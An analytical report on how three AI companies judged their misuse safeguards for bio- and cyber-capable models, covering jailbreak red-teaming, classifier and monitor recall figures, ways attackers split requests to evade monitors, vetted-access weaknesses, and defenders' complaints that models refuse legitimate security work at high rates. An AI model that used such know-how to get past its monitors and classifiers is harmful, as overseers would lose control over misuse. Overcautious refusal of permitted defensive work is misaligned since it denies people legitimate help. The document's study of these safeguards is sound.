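After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wanted the protections ready before they became mandatory and expected to improve them with practice. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic released the model while still studying whether it needed ASL-3, and said it might return the model to the baseline standard if not.

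OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as its first release with High capability in biology. In the system card, a public account of a model's testing and safeguards, the company wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. But its models had been close to the threshold for some time, and it thought several small improvements could together push one over it. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They rated it close to a subject-matter expert on biological questions, though it still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's assessment that an agent without mitigations "could narrow that knowledge gap". *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, called the classification a significant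 step.

The case for precaution was weaker for GPT-5. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4 percent, o3 42 percent, and human experts 22.6 percent. OpenAI applied the High safeguards mainly to prepare for later, more capable updates.

Google relied more on expert opinion. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight internal and seven external experts examined what a poorly resourced attacker would need at each stage of an attack. They estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts. Google concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical capability level, and that deciding whether the model had reached the critical level would take more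 study. The AI Agent Index records that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not reached the critical level.

Precaution makes these judgments harder to check afterward. If a model cannot in fact help a novice, no attack will follow even if its safeguards are poor. A year without an attack is therefore little evidence that the safeguards worked.

### The threat Anthropic chose to cover

The ASL-3 standard requires robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter interpretations that would require it to block every path or stop every attempt, partly because its policy also requires it to fix jailbreaks. That requirement would be pointless if the policy required perfect defenses.

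That argument is a sound reply to a demand for perfection, but the wording it supports is still rather weak. One of the policy's seven criteria requires attackers to be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and a significant obstacle can still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance. Anthropic did match its evidence to each criterion in an appendix, but its overall conclusion is about the obstacles.

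On another point, Anthropic was stricter than its policy. It measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, while the policy's red-teaming criterion sets no fixed date for comparison.

The main attacker in the report closely resembles the novice in the biology example. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and other experts, Anthropic assumed that this person would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, one that keeps the model's answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic set aside attackers who need only a short interaction, such as someone who gets a complete plan in a day and carries it out without further help. It had no confident view of how likely such a scenario was.

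Anthropic supplemented refusal training and real-time classifiers with slower offline monitors that looked for jailbreaks the classifiers missed. It also offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. It expected to fix many flaws within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months. Anthropic let some customers bypass the classifiers after vetting those customers by hand.

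Anthropic initially trained the deployed classifiers to block help only with biological weapons, although the capability threshold also covers other kinds of weapons. It was still considering whether to extend the classifiers to those.

### The evidence behind Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's largest human test was the public challenge of February 2025. Anthropic reported that the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours to get answers to all eight questions, and averaged 50 hours. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

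However, the challenge used questions about chemical weapons and tested different classifiers from the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. Cunningham and colleagues later found that a similar design took an average of only 27 hours to jailbreak fully, which supports that concern.

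Anthropic compared the new system with the earlier one by replaying attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1 percent of them, and the candidate for release blocked 98.3 percent, reducing the share that got through by about three-quarters. Anthropic also used known jailbreaking methods to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, of which the new classifiers blocked 99.7 percent.

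These results show that the new classifiers handled old attacks well, but not that people would need as long to invent new ones. Direct evidence on that comes from the human test closest to the deployed system, a bounty program that Anthropic ran shortly before launch with the ASL-3 classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That program and other red-teaming turned up a "small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found a fix for each. Anthropic did not publish how many there were, how long they took to find or how many people looked, so outsiders know less about this test than about the other human tests.

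The company also studied whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience and gave them up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight people could use only the internet, and eight had a model without safeguards. The other eight had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it.

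People with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, although Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The trial was big enough to detect the large uplift from the unprotected model, but with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate uplift from the jailbreak. Anthropic also cautioned against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

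The public challenge offers weaker support for the same idea. Across the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks earned about 69 percent as many points for detail as an unprotected model. Anthropic wrote that the unprotected model scored consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbreaks did better, with 4.8 points against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the scores don't measure how much detail they could have extracted.

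Anthropic's evidence on repair is stronger. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and retrained a classifier on variations of the older half. Retraining cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. People had devised those newer attacks, so this test is more realistic than one that uses only artificial variations. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked on one advanced biology test from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

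### Seven routes to a weapon

Anthropic then had to argue from these measurements to a conclusion about the whole system. It considered seven ways in which an attacker might get persistent help:

1. They use a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online.
2. They discover a universal jailbreak themselves.
3. They obtain a secret one from someone else, perhaps on a black market.
4. They become a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's access.
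5. They steal the model's weights.
6. Someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy widely available.
7. They piece together what they need from questions that look harmless.

Anthropic considered the first route the most important, because public jailbreaks already existed for most AI models and required no special skill. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks for its protected models would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", and that they would probably make the models' answers somewhat worse.

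This is the closest Anthropic came to a numerical estimate of what would remain after repair. It allows for up to 37 to 73 days a year with an unrepaired jailbreak. If each repair took five days, people could publish between seven and 15 such jailbreaks a year without exceeding that limit. In the illustrative calculation with invented figures, 73 days would double the year's risk. Anthropic did not publish how it derived the estimate, so outsiders can't tell how it combined the difficulty of finding a jailbreak with the time needed to notice and fix it.

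Anthropic judged the other six routes unlikely. For the second and third, it reasoned that an attacker would benefit only if they got a jailbreak well before bounty hunters, red-teamers or people who post jailbreaks publicly found it. The highest bounty works out at $520 an hour for 50 hours of work, which may persuade many people to report what they find. But a criminal buyer could pay more, so Anthropic planned to watch black-market prices.

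Anthropic's argument that the seventh route is unlikely has less support. Anthropic said it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get dangerous help through harmless-looking questions, but it published no separate test of how well they did this. The risk of weight theft depends on security measures, which jailbreaking cannot test.

Anthropic's argument is harder to assess because the company kept the details of its threat models and its evidence about partners' platforms internal. It also published no recall figures for its offline monitors, which it described as potentially better than its real-time classifiers. Its evidence gives good reason to believe that novices would find the protected model much harder to exploit than one with refusal training alone, but estimating how often a determined attacker would still succeed is a matter of judgment.

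### ChatGPT agent's monitors and testers

OpenAI covered a wider range of attackers than Anthropic. Its formal threshold concerned novices, but the experts it consulted also worried about models helping trained biologists create or modify known threats, so OpenAI designed safeguards against both groups. With the experts' help, it mapped the steps needed to turn a respiratory virus into a weapon and identified which steps an attacker could not skip and where AI would help most.

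OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help with hazardous research that also has legitimate uses. It then added two monitors, a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checks whether the content is safe to show. Both cover the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer. The company could also ban accounts, and it set up a bug bounty and a team to fix jailbreaks.

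Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published recall figures for its monitors. The first monitor caught 96 percent of biology-related content in a test designed to resemble ordinary traffic. The second caught 83.8 percent of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, which included attacks an earlier version had missed. On difficult prompts from biosafety experts, the model answered safely 87.9 percent of the time through its training alone.

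If these rates applied to the same prompts and the failures were independent, about 2 percent of difficult requests would get past every layer. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, or higher, if the same ways of disguising a request work against several layers. The second monitor's precision of 64.7 percent does not apply to ordinary use, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

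Human testers found faults in the early versions. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of safeguards but not all. FAR.AI considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way, but warned that the monitoring of the agent's reasoning could be a single point of failure.

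The UK's AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The Institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker could not, so the number may overstate what an outsider would find in the same time. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to have the Institute test the updated system further. It did not report retest results in the card, so the published evidence does not show how long the repaired system would resist attack.

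OpenAI also tested novices with technical training outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes, one with only the internet and one with the agent as well. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8 percent without the agent and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Its statistical tests suggest the true effects were below that level but do not rule out smaller ones.

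This evidence doesn't support everything OpenAI inferred from it. The company cited the quizzes as a reason to think that users could not piece together dangerous knowledge over several sessions, but a one-hour quiz can't show what someone could piece together over weeks. Abrin and anthrax also differ from the respiratory virus that OpenAI used to map the attack.

OpenAI's test of enforcement had a similar weakness. The company sent two days of red-team traffic through its monitoring and review process, and staff banned every active red-teamer. This shows that the whole process worked, at least against users who make many suspicious requests, but an attacker who asks a few careful questions a week would be harder to catch.

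The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. In its published reasoning, OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It expected that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that attackers would risk a ban, and that its repair team would fix any jailbreaks that became public. It also acknowledged that policy boundaries were sometimes unclear and that dangerous information might briefly appear while the agent was working, but considered both risks small enough.

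OpenAI also claimed that its security controls reduced the risk of someone stealing a version of the model that lacks refusals. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published about a week after the launch, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard for security. The critique added that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it, because the standard is vague.

### The same safeguards on GPT-5

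For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the threat model, the classification of dangerous content and the three supporting claims about robustness, enforcement and security. It applied the two monitors to all traffic from the model's reasoning versions. It also added "safe completions", a training method meant to make the model's own responses more robust. The Safety Advisory Group again found the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that OpenAI summarized publicly.

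SecureBio reported that GPT-5 with its mitigations refused every prompt in the longer biological tasks, including those that required the model to act as an agent. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had decided in April not to rely on results of this kind. In SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, which mostly measure scientific knowledge, the model rarely or never refused.

The two results also show why a refusal rate is hard to interpret, and neither company's figure directly measures safety. A company would want the rate to be high for weapons work and low for ordinary virology, but a lot of work falls between the two. Anthropic's release candidate blocked 72.3 percent of the questions in SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic said it didn't aim to block them all because the test leaves out the most hazardous material.

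### Google's unpublished safety case

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with much the same kinds of safeguards as its rivals. Google DeepMind described interventions in the model and the system around it, limits on how many requests a user can make, automated monitoring with human review, and account bans. Red teams tested the safeguards against both universal jailbreaks and those that work on a single question.

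The company published many more details about the model's capabilities than about its protections. It gave scores on biology and chemistry tests, the number of experts who assessed the model and a summary of their conclusions. It wrote that the safeguards made it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information, but did not publish how many attacks they blocked, how long red-teamers tried, what faults the red-teamers found or how much misuse the monitors caught.

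Google based its decision on an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Its framework required a safety case only for models that had reached the critical level, so Google did more than it had to for a model whose status was uncertain. But readers can't see the safety case, so they can't check whether the mitigations addressed the risks Google had identified. The published capability tests don't show this either, because Google ran them without the mitigations.

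### The assumption that attackers need time

All three companies assumed that an attacker would need help over a long period, and this assumption supports much of their reasoning. If a novice needs dozens of answers over several months, a partial jailbreak is less dangerous, a monitor has many chances to detect the misuse, and engineers have time to fix a flaw.

Some evidence supports the assumption. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that novices would still need laboratory skills and good judgment, and that the real threat came from a resourceful, persistent novice.

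However, according to the same system card, two SecureBio virologists found that the agent could handle a complex request in a single interaction, combining background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help. As models do more per request, an attacker may need fewer requests, which would give monitors fewer chances to detect misuse, even though the laboratory work would still take time.

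Anthropic promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access. It also argued that its safeguards would reduce the risk from short interactions, though it was less sure by how much. Outsiders can't easily test the assumption because the companies have, understandably, withheld details of their threat models that could help an attacker. The companies' agreement is also weaker support than it seems, since Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted SecureBio.

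| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the capability | Not ruled out | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided |
| Attackers considered | People with basic technical training | Novices and trained biologists | People with few resources |
| Published measurements of blocking | 98.3% of replayed attacks; 99.7% of disguised biology questions | Recall of 96% for the first monitor and 83.8% for the second, on different tests | None |
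| Human attacks on the safeguards | Public challenge on an earlier system; pre-launch bounty of unstated size | 16 experts, FAR.AI, and UK and US government testers | Red teams of unstated size |
| Faults reported before release | A "small number" of jailbreaks | Seven universal attacks, three partial vulnerabilities and 16 submissions above the risk thresholds | None published |
| Tests of novices | 24 people, eight of them with a jailbreak | Quizzes with 33 to 48 people per condition | None published |
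| Main inference | Effective public jailbreaks will rarely be available | New jailbreaks will be hard to find, and bans and repairs will limit their use | The mitigations address the identified risks |
| Main material withheld | Threat model details, pre-launch bounty totals, evidence on partners' platforms | Full Safeguards Report | Safety case, threat models, red-team results |

OpenAI gave government testers inside information and published what they found, so its longer list of faults doesn't mean that its safeguards were worse. A company that tests or publishes less will have a shorter list. The table is a better guide to how much an outsider can check than to which model was safest.

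### Routine use in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was applying the High safeguards to more of its products. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Instant, the first Instant model it treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI described its overall approach to mitigation as similar to its approach for earlier models in the series, and its account of the biological safeguards is about a page long.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date", after targeted red-teaming in biology and cybersecurity. That is a comparison with OpenAI's earlier safeguards. It doesn't show how much risk remained, which also depends on what the new model could do. OpenAI generally applied GPT-5.5's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro because the two share an underlying model. It tested Pro separately where it thought Pro's extra computation could materially change the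 risk or the safeguards needed.

OpenAI anticipated this reuse in its framework. Evidence that a monitor is hard for attackers to evade may well carry over to a similar product. The harm from each evasion is less likely to stay the same, because a jailbreak that made a 2025 model useless to a novice might leave a stronger model able to help. Anthropic's trial with 24 people tested this for one jailbreak on one model, so a company whose case relies partly on degraded answers would have to repeat the experiment as its models improve.

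## Vetted access and the judgment on Critical cyber capability

In judging their safeguards against biological misuse, the companies relied mostly on blocking dangerous answers and catching the people who asked for them. Their judgments about cyberattacks depend more on controlling who can use the model. OpenAI's framework lets the company claim that a deployment is safe because the people given access will not use the model to cause severe harm, which it calls trust-based access. By November 2026, OpenAI was relying on that claim for a model at Critical, the highest capability level in its framework.

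### What a claim of trust has to show

Suppose a small firm that tests other companies' defenses asks for a version of a model that will write exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. If the AI company agrees and argues that this is safe, it is assuming that:

1. The firm is what it claims to be.
2. Nobody who will use the account wants to cause severe harm.
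3. Nobody else can get into the account.
4. The firm's staff will use the model only on systems they have permission to attack.
5. The exploits will not reach anyone else through a leak, a theft or a sale.

An AI company can test some of these assumptions. It can pay people to apply in the name of invented firms and count how many are granted access. It can hire testers to try to take over accounts, and it can check whether a customer has written permission for the systems it attacks.

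Intent is harder to check. A clean record and a signed promise are some evidence of good intent, but an employee can turn malicious later, and a criminal who runs a real consulting business might pass every check. Leaks may be even harder to check for, because the AI company can't track an exploit once the customer has downloaded it.

If a vetted customer caused severe harm, that would show the vetting had failed at least once, but a year without such a case would be only weak evidence that the vetting works. Companies tend to admit well-known organizations first, so the good behavior of the first 50 customers is poor evidence of how the next 5,000 will behave.

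### Why cyber depends on trust more than biology

A defender who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit to learn how dangerous it is, and an attacker would write much the same exploit. The difference is the owner's permission, without which breaking into a server is a crime rather than routine work. A model usually can't verify that permission from the request, so someone has to check it outside the conversation.

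Biology has the same problem, as the vaccine laboratory in earlier examples shows, but to a lesser degree. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its monitors restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or scaling up a restricted process. Most biologists can work without that help. The cyber restrictions cover large-scale vulnerability searches by AI agents and exploits that chain several flaws together, both of which many professional testers want from a strong model. OpenAI also opens its cyber program to individuals, while its biology program is for vetted organizations.

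Refusing to help a defender can also leave everyone less safe, because the software flaw exists whether or not the defender finds it. A patch can protect every user of the software within days, while vaccines take longer to protect people.

OpenAI expected this problem before it had a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company began planning as though every new model could reach High capability, the level below Critical. In the preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its safeguards as an attempt to make malicious use at scale harder while allowing the everyday work of securing systems.

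That aim is reasonable when an attacker needs scale to do severe damage, but less so for a model that can break into hardened systems, because a single exploit may be enough. OpenAI describes three catastrophic scenarios for Astra: a "wormable" exploit that spreads from machine to machine by itself, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system.

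### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI runs its vetted access for cybersecurity through Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for authorized work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

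OpenAI introduced the first model for the upper tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on August 10, 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, the company controls Daybreak access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. It also planned to require hardware security keys for individual accounts from September. A thief could not then log in with a stolen password alone, but might still take over a computer where the customer was already logged in.

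OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners who use the controlled models on their customers' behalf without giving those customers access. A hospital, for example, could have its network tested this way while OpenAI vets only the partner.

OpenAI published figures on how much the Blue tier changes what users can do. The table gives the share of tasks that two models completed. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw can be used, and red-teaming here means simulated attacks on a computer system.

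| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue access, both models also completed every task in the defensive work of finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities. But Astra with Blue access fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so the tier still blocks most advanced help.

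These figures measure how useful the tier is to honest people, but they also indicate how good the vetting has to be. Suppose attackers get the same completion rates for proof-of-concept exploits as in the table, and a share *q* of them obtain Blue access. The rest have standard access. On average, Astra would complete this percentage of their tasks:

2.4 + 89.6 × *q*

If *q* is 2.7 percent, so that one attacker in 37 gets through the vetting, the average doubles to 4.8 percent and attackers obtain twice as many exploits. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.7 percent of sham applicants get in, OpenAI would need to receive about 110 independent sham applications and reject them all.

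This probably overstates the danger. A skilled attacker could jailbreak the standard version and do better than 2.4 percent, which would make Blue access a smaller gain. OpenAI also monitors vetted users and still blocks the highest-risk help, and most proof-of-concept exploits fall far short of a catastrophe. But OpenAI published no test of its vetting in the Astra system card, so outsiders can't estimate *q*, and its own threat model included compromised trusted identities.

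### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The 2025 framework said that OpenAI should halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Unlike the rule for High capability, this one applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

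On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal activities that did not meet its strengthened security controls, but did not halt all work on the model. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also said it had scaled up robustness testing of its safeguards, but gave no results.

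Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the response as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. "Slowing" fairly describes what happened, but the framework used the word "halt".

By August 18, some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements and were going ahead, but many others remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, having held the run back until the new requirements were in place.

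OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1. In one expert-led test, Astra had to break into a widely used browser without guidance from its supervisors. It took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. Astra also developed an exploit in less than 12 hours that gave it greater privileges on a hardened operating system.

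Outside evidence was a little less clear. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The designation seems right given OpenAI's own results, although the condition of "many" hardened systems is demanding and the published expert tests cover only two.

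### Whether the standard came first

OpenAI said in its August 18 account that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements and allowed only work that met them to continue. Those requirements mainly concerned what the model might do inside OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gave the first public description of what Critical safeguards against misuse by customers must achieve. They had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. By then, some Astra work had been continuing for more than three weeks. OpenAI may have had a fuller internal standard, but the public record contains no complete Critical standard from before the work continued.

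OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The halting rule applied to a model that had reached the threshold, and until September 1 the company had only failed to rule out that its model had done so. A total halt would also have stopped the evaluations needed to settle the question. The rule has arguably served its purpose if all unsafe work stops, even though protected work continues.

The first part of this defense is the weakest, because OpenAI had treated models as High in biology without proof that they were, and a precaution that makes sense at High makes more sense at Critical. The rest depends on whether the new controls were good enough. OpenAI made that judgment while it was still writing the controls, so no one could check the decision against a fixed standard. The 2025 LessWrong critique of the framework had warned about this kind of latitude when it objected that OpenAI never defined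 "sufficiently".

OpenAI used the same word for Astra when it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It still did not specify how much risk could remain.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

With the September 1 announcement, OpenAI published one main measurement of robustness to misuse. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not include the classifiers that protect the model in the product.

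The improvement is large, and half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. But the comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI's attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also did worse on cyber than on the other four categories. In biology, for example, it refused 97.3 percent of high-risk requests and 98.2 percent of severe ones. An attacker who kept trying cyber jailbreaks would probably still get past the model's refusals before long.

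The system card, published with the release on September 3, described the safeguards such an attacker would face next. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI also runs the same two monitors it uses for biology, a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model. Accounts that look risky can lose access to the more powerful features or get a version of the model that refuses most dual-use requests.

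OpenAI considered that an attacker might split an attack into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions or accounts. It expanded the context its monitors consider, but described this as a measure for high-risk users, so an attacker who had not yet aroused suspicion might face narrower monitoring. OpenAI also found its reasoning monitor about as good as the one for GPT-5.5, although an attacker it fails to catch now gets help from a much stronger model.

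In red-teaming, known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits on the ExploitBench benchmark. But automated searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI said it had put mitigations in place and was continuing to test them. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips.

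Four private organizations also attacked the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock blocked behavior without badly damaging the model's abilities. OpenAI did not publish how long they worked or how many people took part, so their failure can't be used to set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks. A well-funded attacker would lack that information but could spend longer trying.

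The Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch based on a fuller internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient. The public version gives good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that it is hard enough to misuse, given how much more it can do.

OpenAI reduced its dependence on that judgment by staging access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and Daybreak Blue was to follow. Everyone else would get the standard version, where OpenAI accepted more disruption for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

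Expanding access in stages is a sensible response to uncertainty, because OpenAI can correct mistakes while few people have it. But this delays the hardest part of the judgment, which is whether trust-based access still works when OpenAI widens the group beyond people it already knows well.

### GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It rated the model Critical, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. According to CNA, select Daybreak Red customers got the new model first, and all approved customers in that tier were to get it over the following weeks. The same day, OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to the whole tier, so most of these customers got the weaker model first.

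The new model is more capable as well as less restricted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that the model exploited 48.5 percent of the targets in the ExploitGym benchmark, up from 32.1 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CNA reported 588 previously unknown kernel vulnerabilities.

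The Linux work shows how a mistake in vetting could do harm. TechCrunch reported that the work cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is less than $1,300 per vulnerability, which many criminal groups could afford. OpenAI's researchers reported flaws to the maintainers, but a malicious customer would keep them secret, and even an honest one might store exploits for unpatched flaws where a thief could find them.

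OpenAI added identity and account security requirements, protections against stolen credentials, and checks that block some high-risk help even for vetted customers. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior. OpenAI and Dragos, an industrial security company, tested OpenAI's protections in a laboratory, using requests that progressed from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorized control of devices.

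These measures address several of the assumptions behind a claim of trust. Account protections make impersonation less likely, and monitoring may catch a customer who attacks systems outside their authorization. Neither can do much about an exploit that a customer obtained legitimately and later leaked.

In a test with a tempting but forbidden target, GPT-6 Cyber left the target alone 99.93 percent of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them. The test measures whether the model stays within its assigned task. The result is not evidence that vetting works, because a malicious customer could make the victim part of the task.

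OpenAI said at the launch that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by malicious cyber actors. As general models become harder to jailbreak, some of those people will probably try to get through vetting by posing as defenders.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has also split access by releasing one model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* noted that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, now keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

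A paired release makes the judgment easier to analyze because both versions have the same underlying abilities, so any difference in misuse risk must come from the safeguards and the users. A company can run one capability evaluation and then make two separate arguments, one mainly about robustness and monitoring, the other mainly about trust. OpenAI does much the same when it offers Astra with and without Daybreak Blue.

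GPT-6 Cyber is different because OpenAI trained it further for cyber work. OpenAI reported that the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so someone who fully jailbroke Astra would still lack some of the capability that Daybreak Red customers have. With a paired release, a complete jailbreak of the more restricted version could give an attacker nearly everything the vetted customers get, so the separation depends on that version's safeguards. However, an attacker who passes the vetting gains more from a specialized model.

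### The defenders' complaint

Many of the people vetted access is meant to help think it is too limited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models were refusing defenders' requests at high rates. By November, TechCrunch reported, some security researchers were arguing that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

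Alex Goller of the security company Illumio was more positive, calling the two-tier system "a good first step", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

The researchers' complaint is about marginal risk, so its strength depends on how capable the open models are. If those models can already do the advanced work that Blue withholds, OpenAI's limits burden defenders and barely slow attackers. If they can't, the limits help keep that ability from attackers. OpenAI could test this by removing the refusals from the best open-weight models and running them on the same advanced requests given to Astra with Blue access, which completed 3.5 percent of them. A high score would be a good reason to loosen the tier, while a low one would support keeping the most advanced help in Daybreak Red.

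## Who makes the judgment and who checks it

The person who decides whether to loosen an access tier or release a model usually did not run the tests. Judging whether safeguards suffice involves four jobs. In the biology example, engineers build the classifiers and monitors meant to keep the novice from getting dangerous help, and testers attack them. Someone then judges from the results whether the remaining risk is low enough, and someone approves the release.

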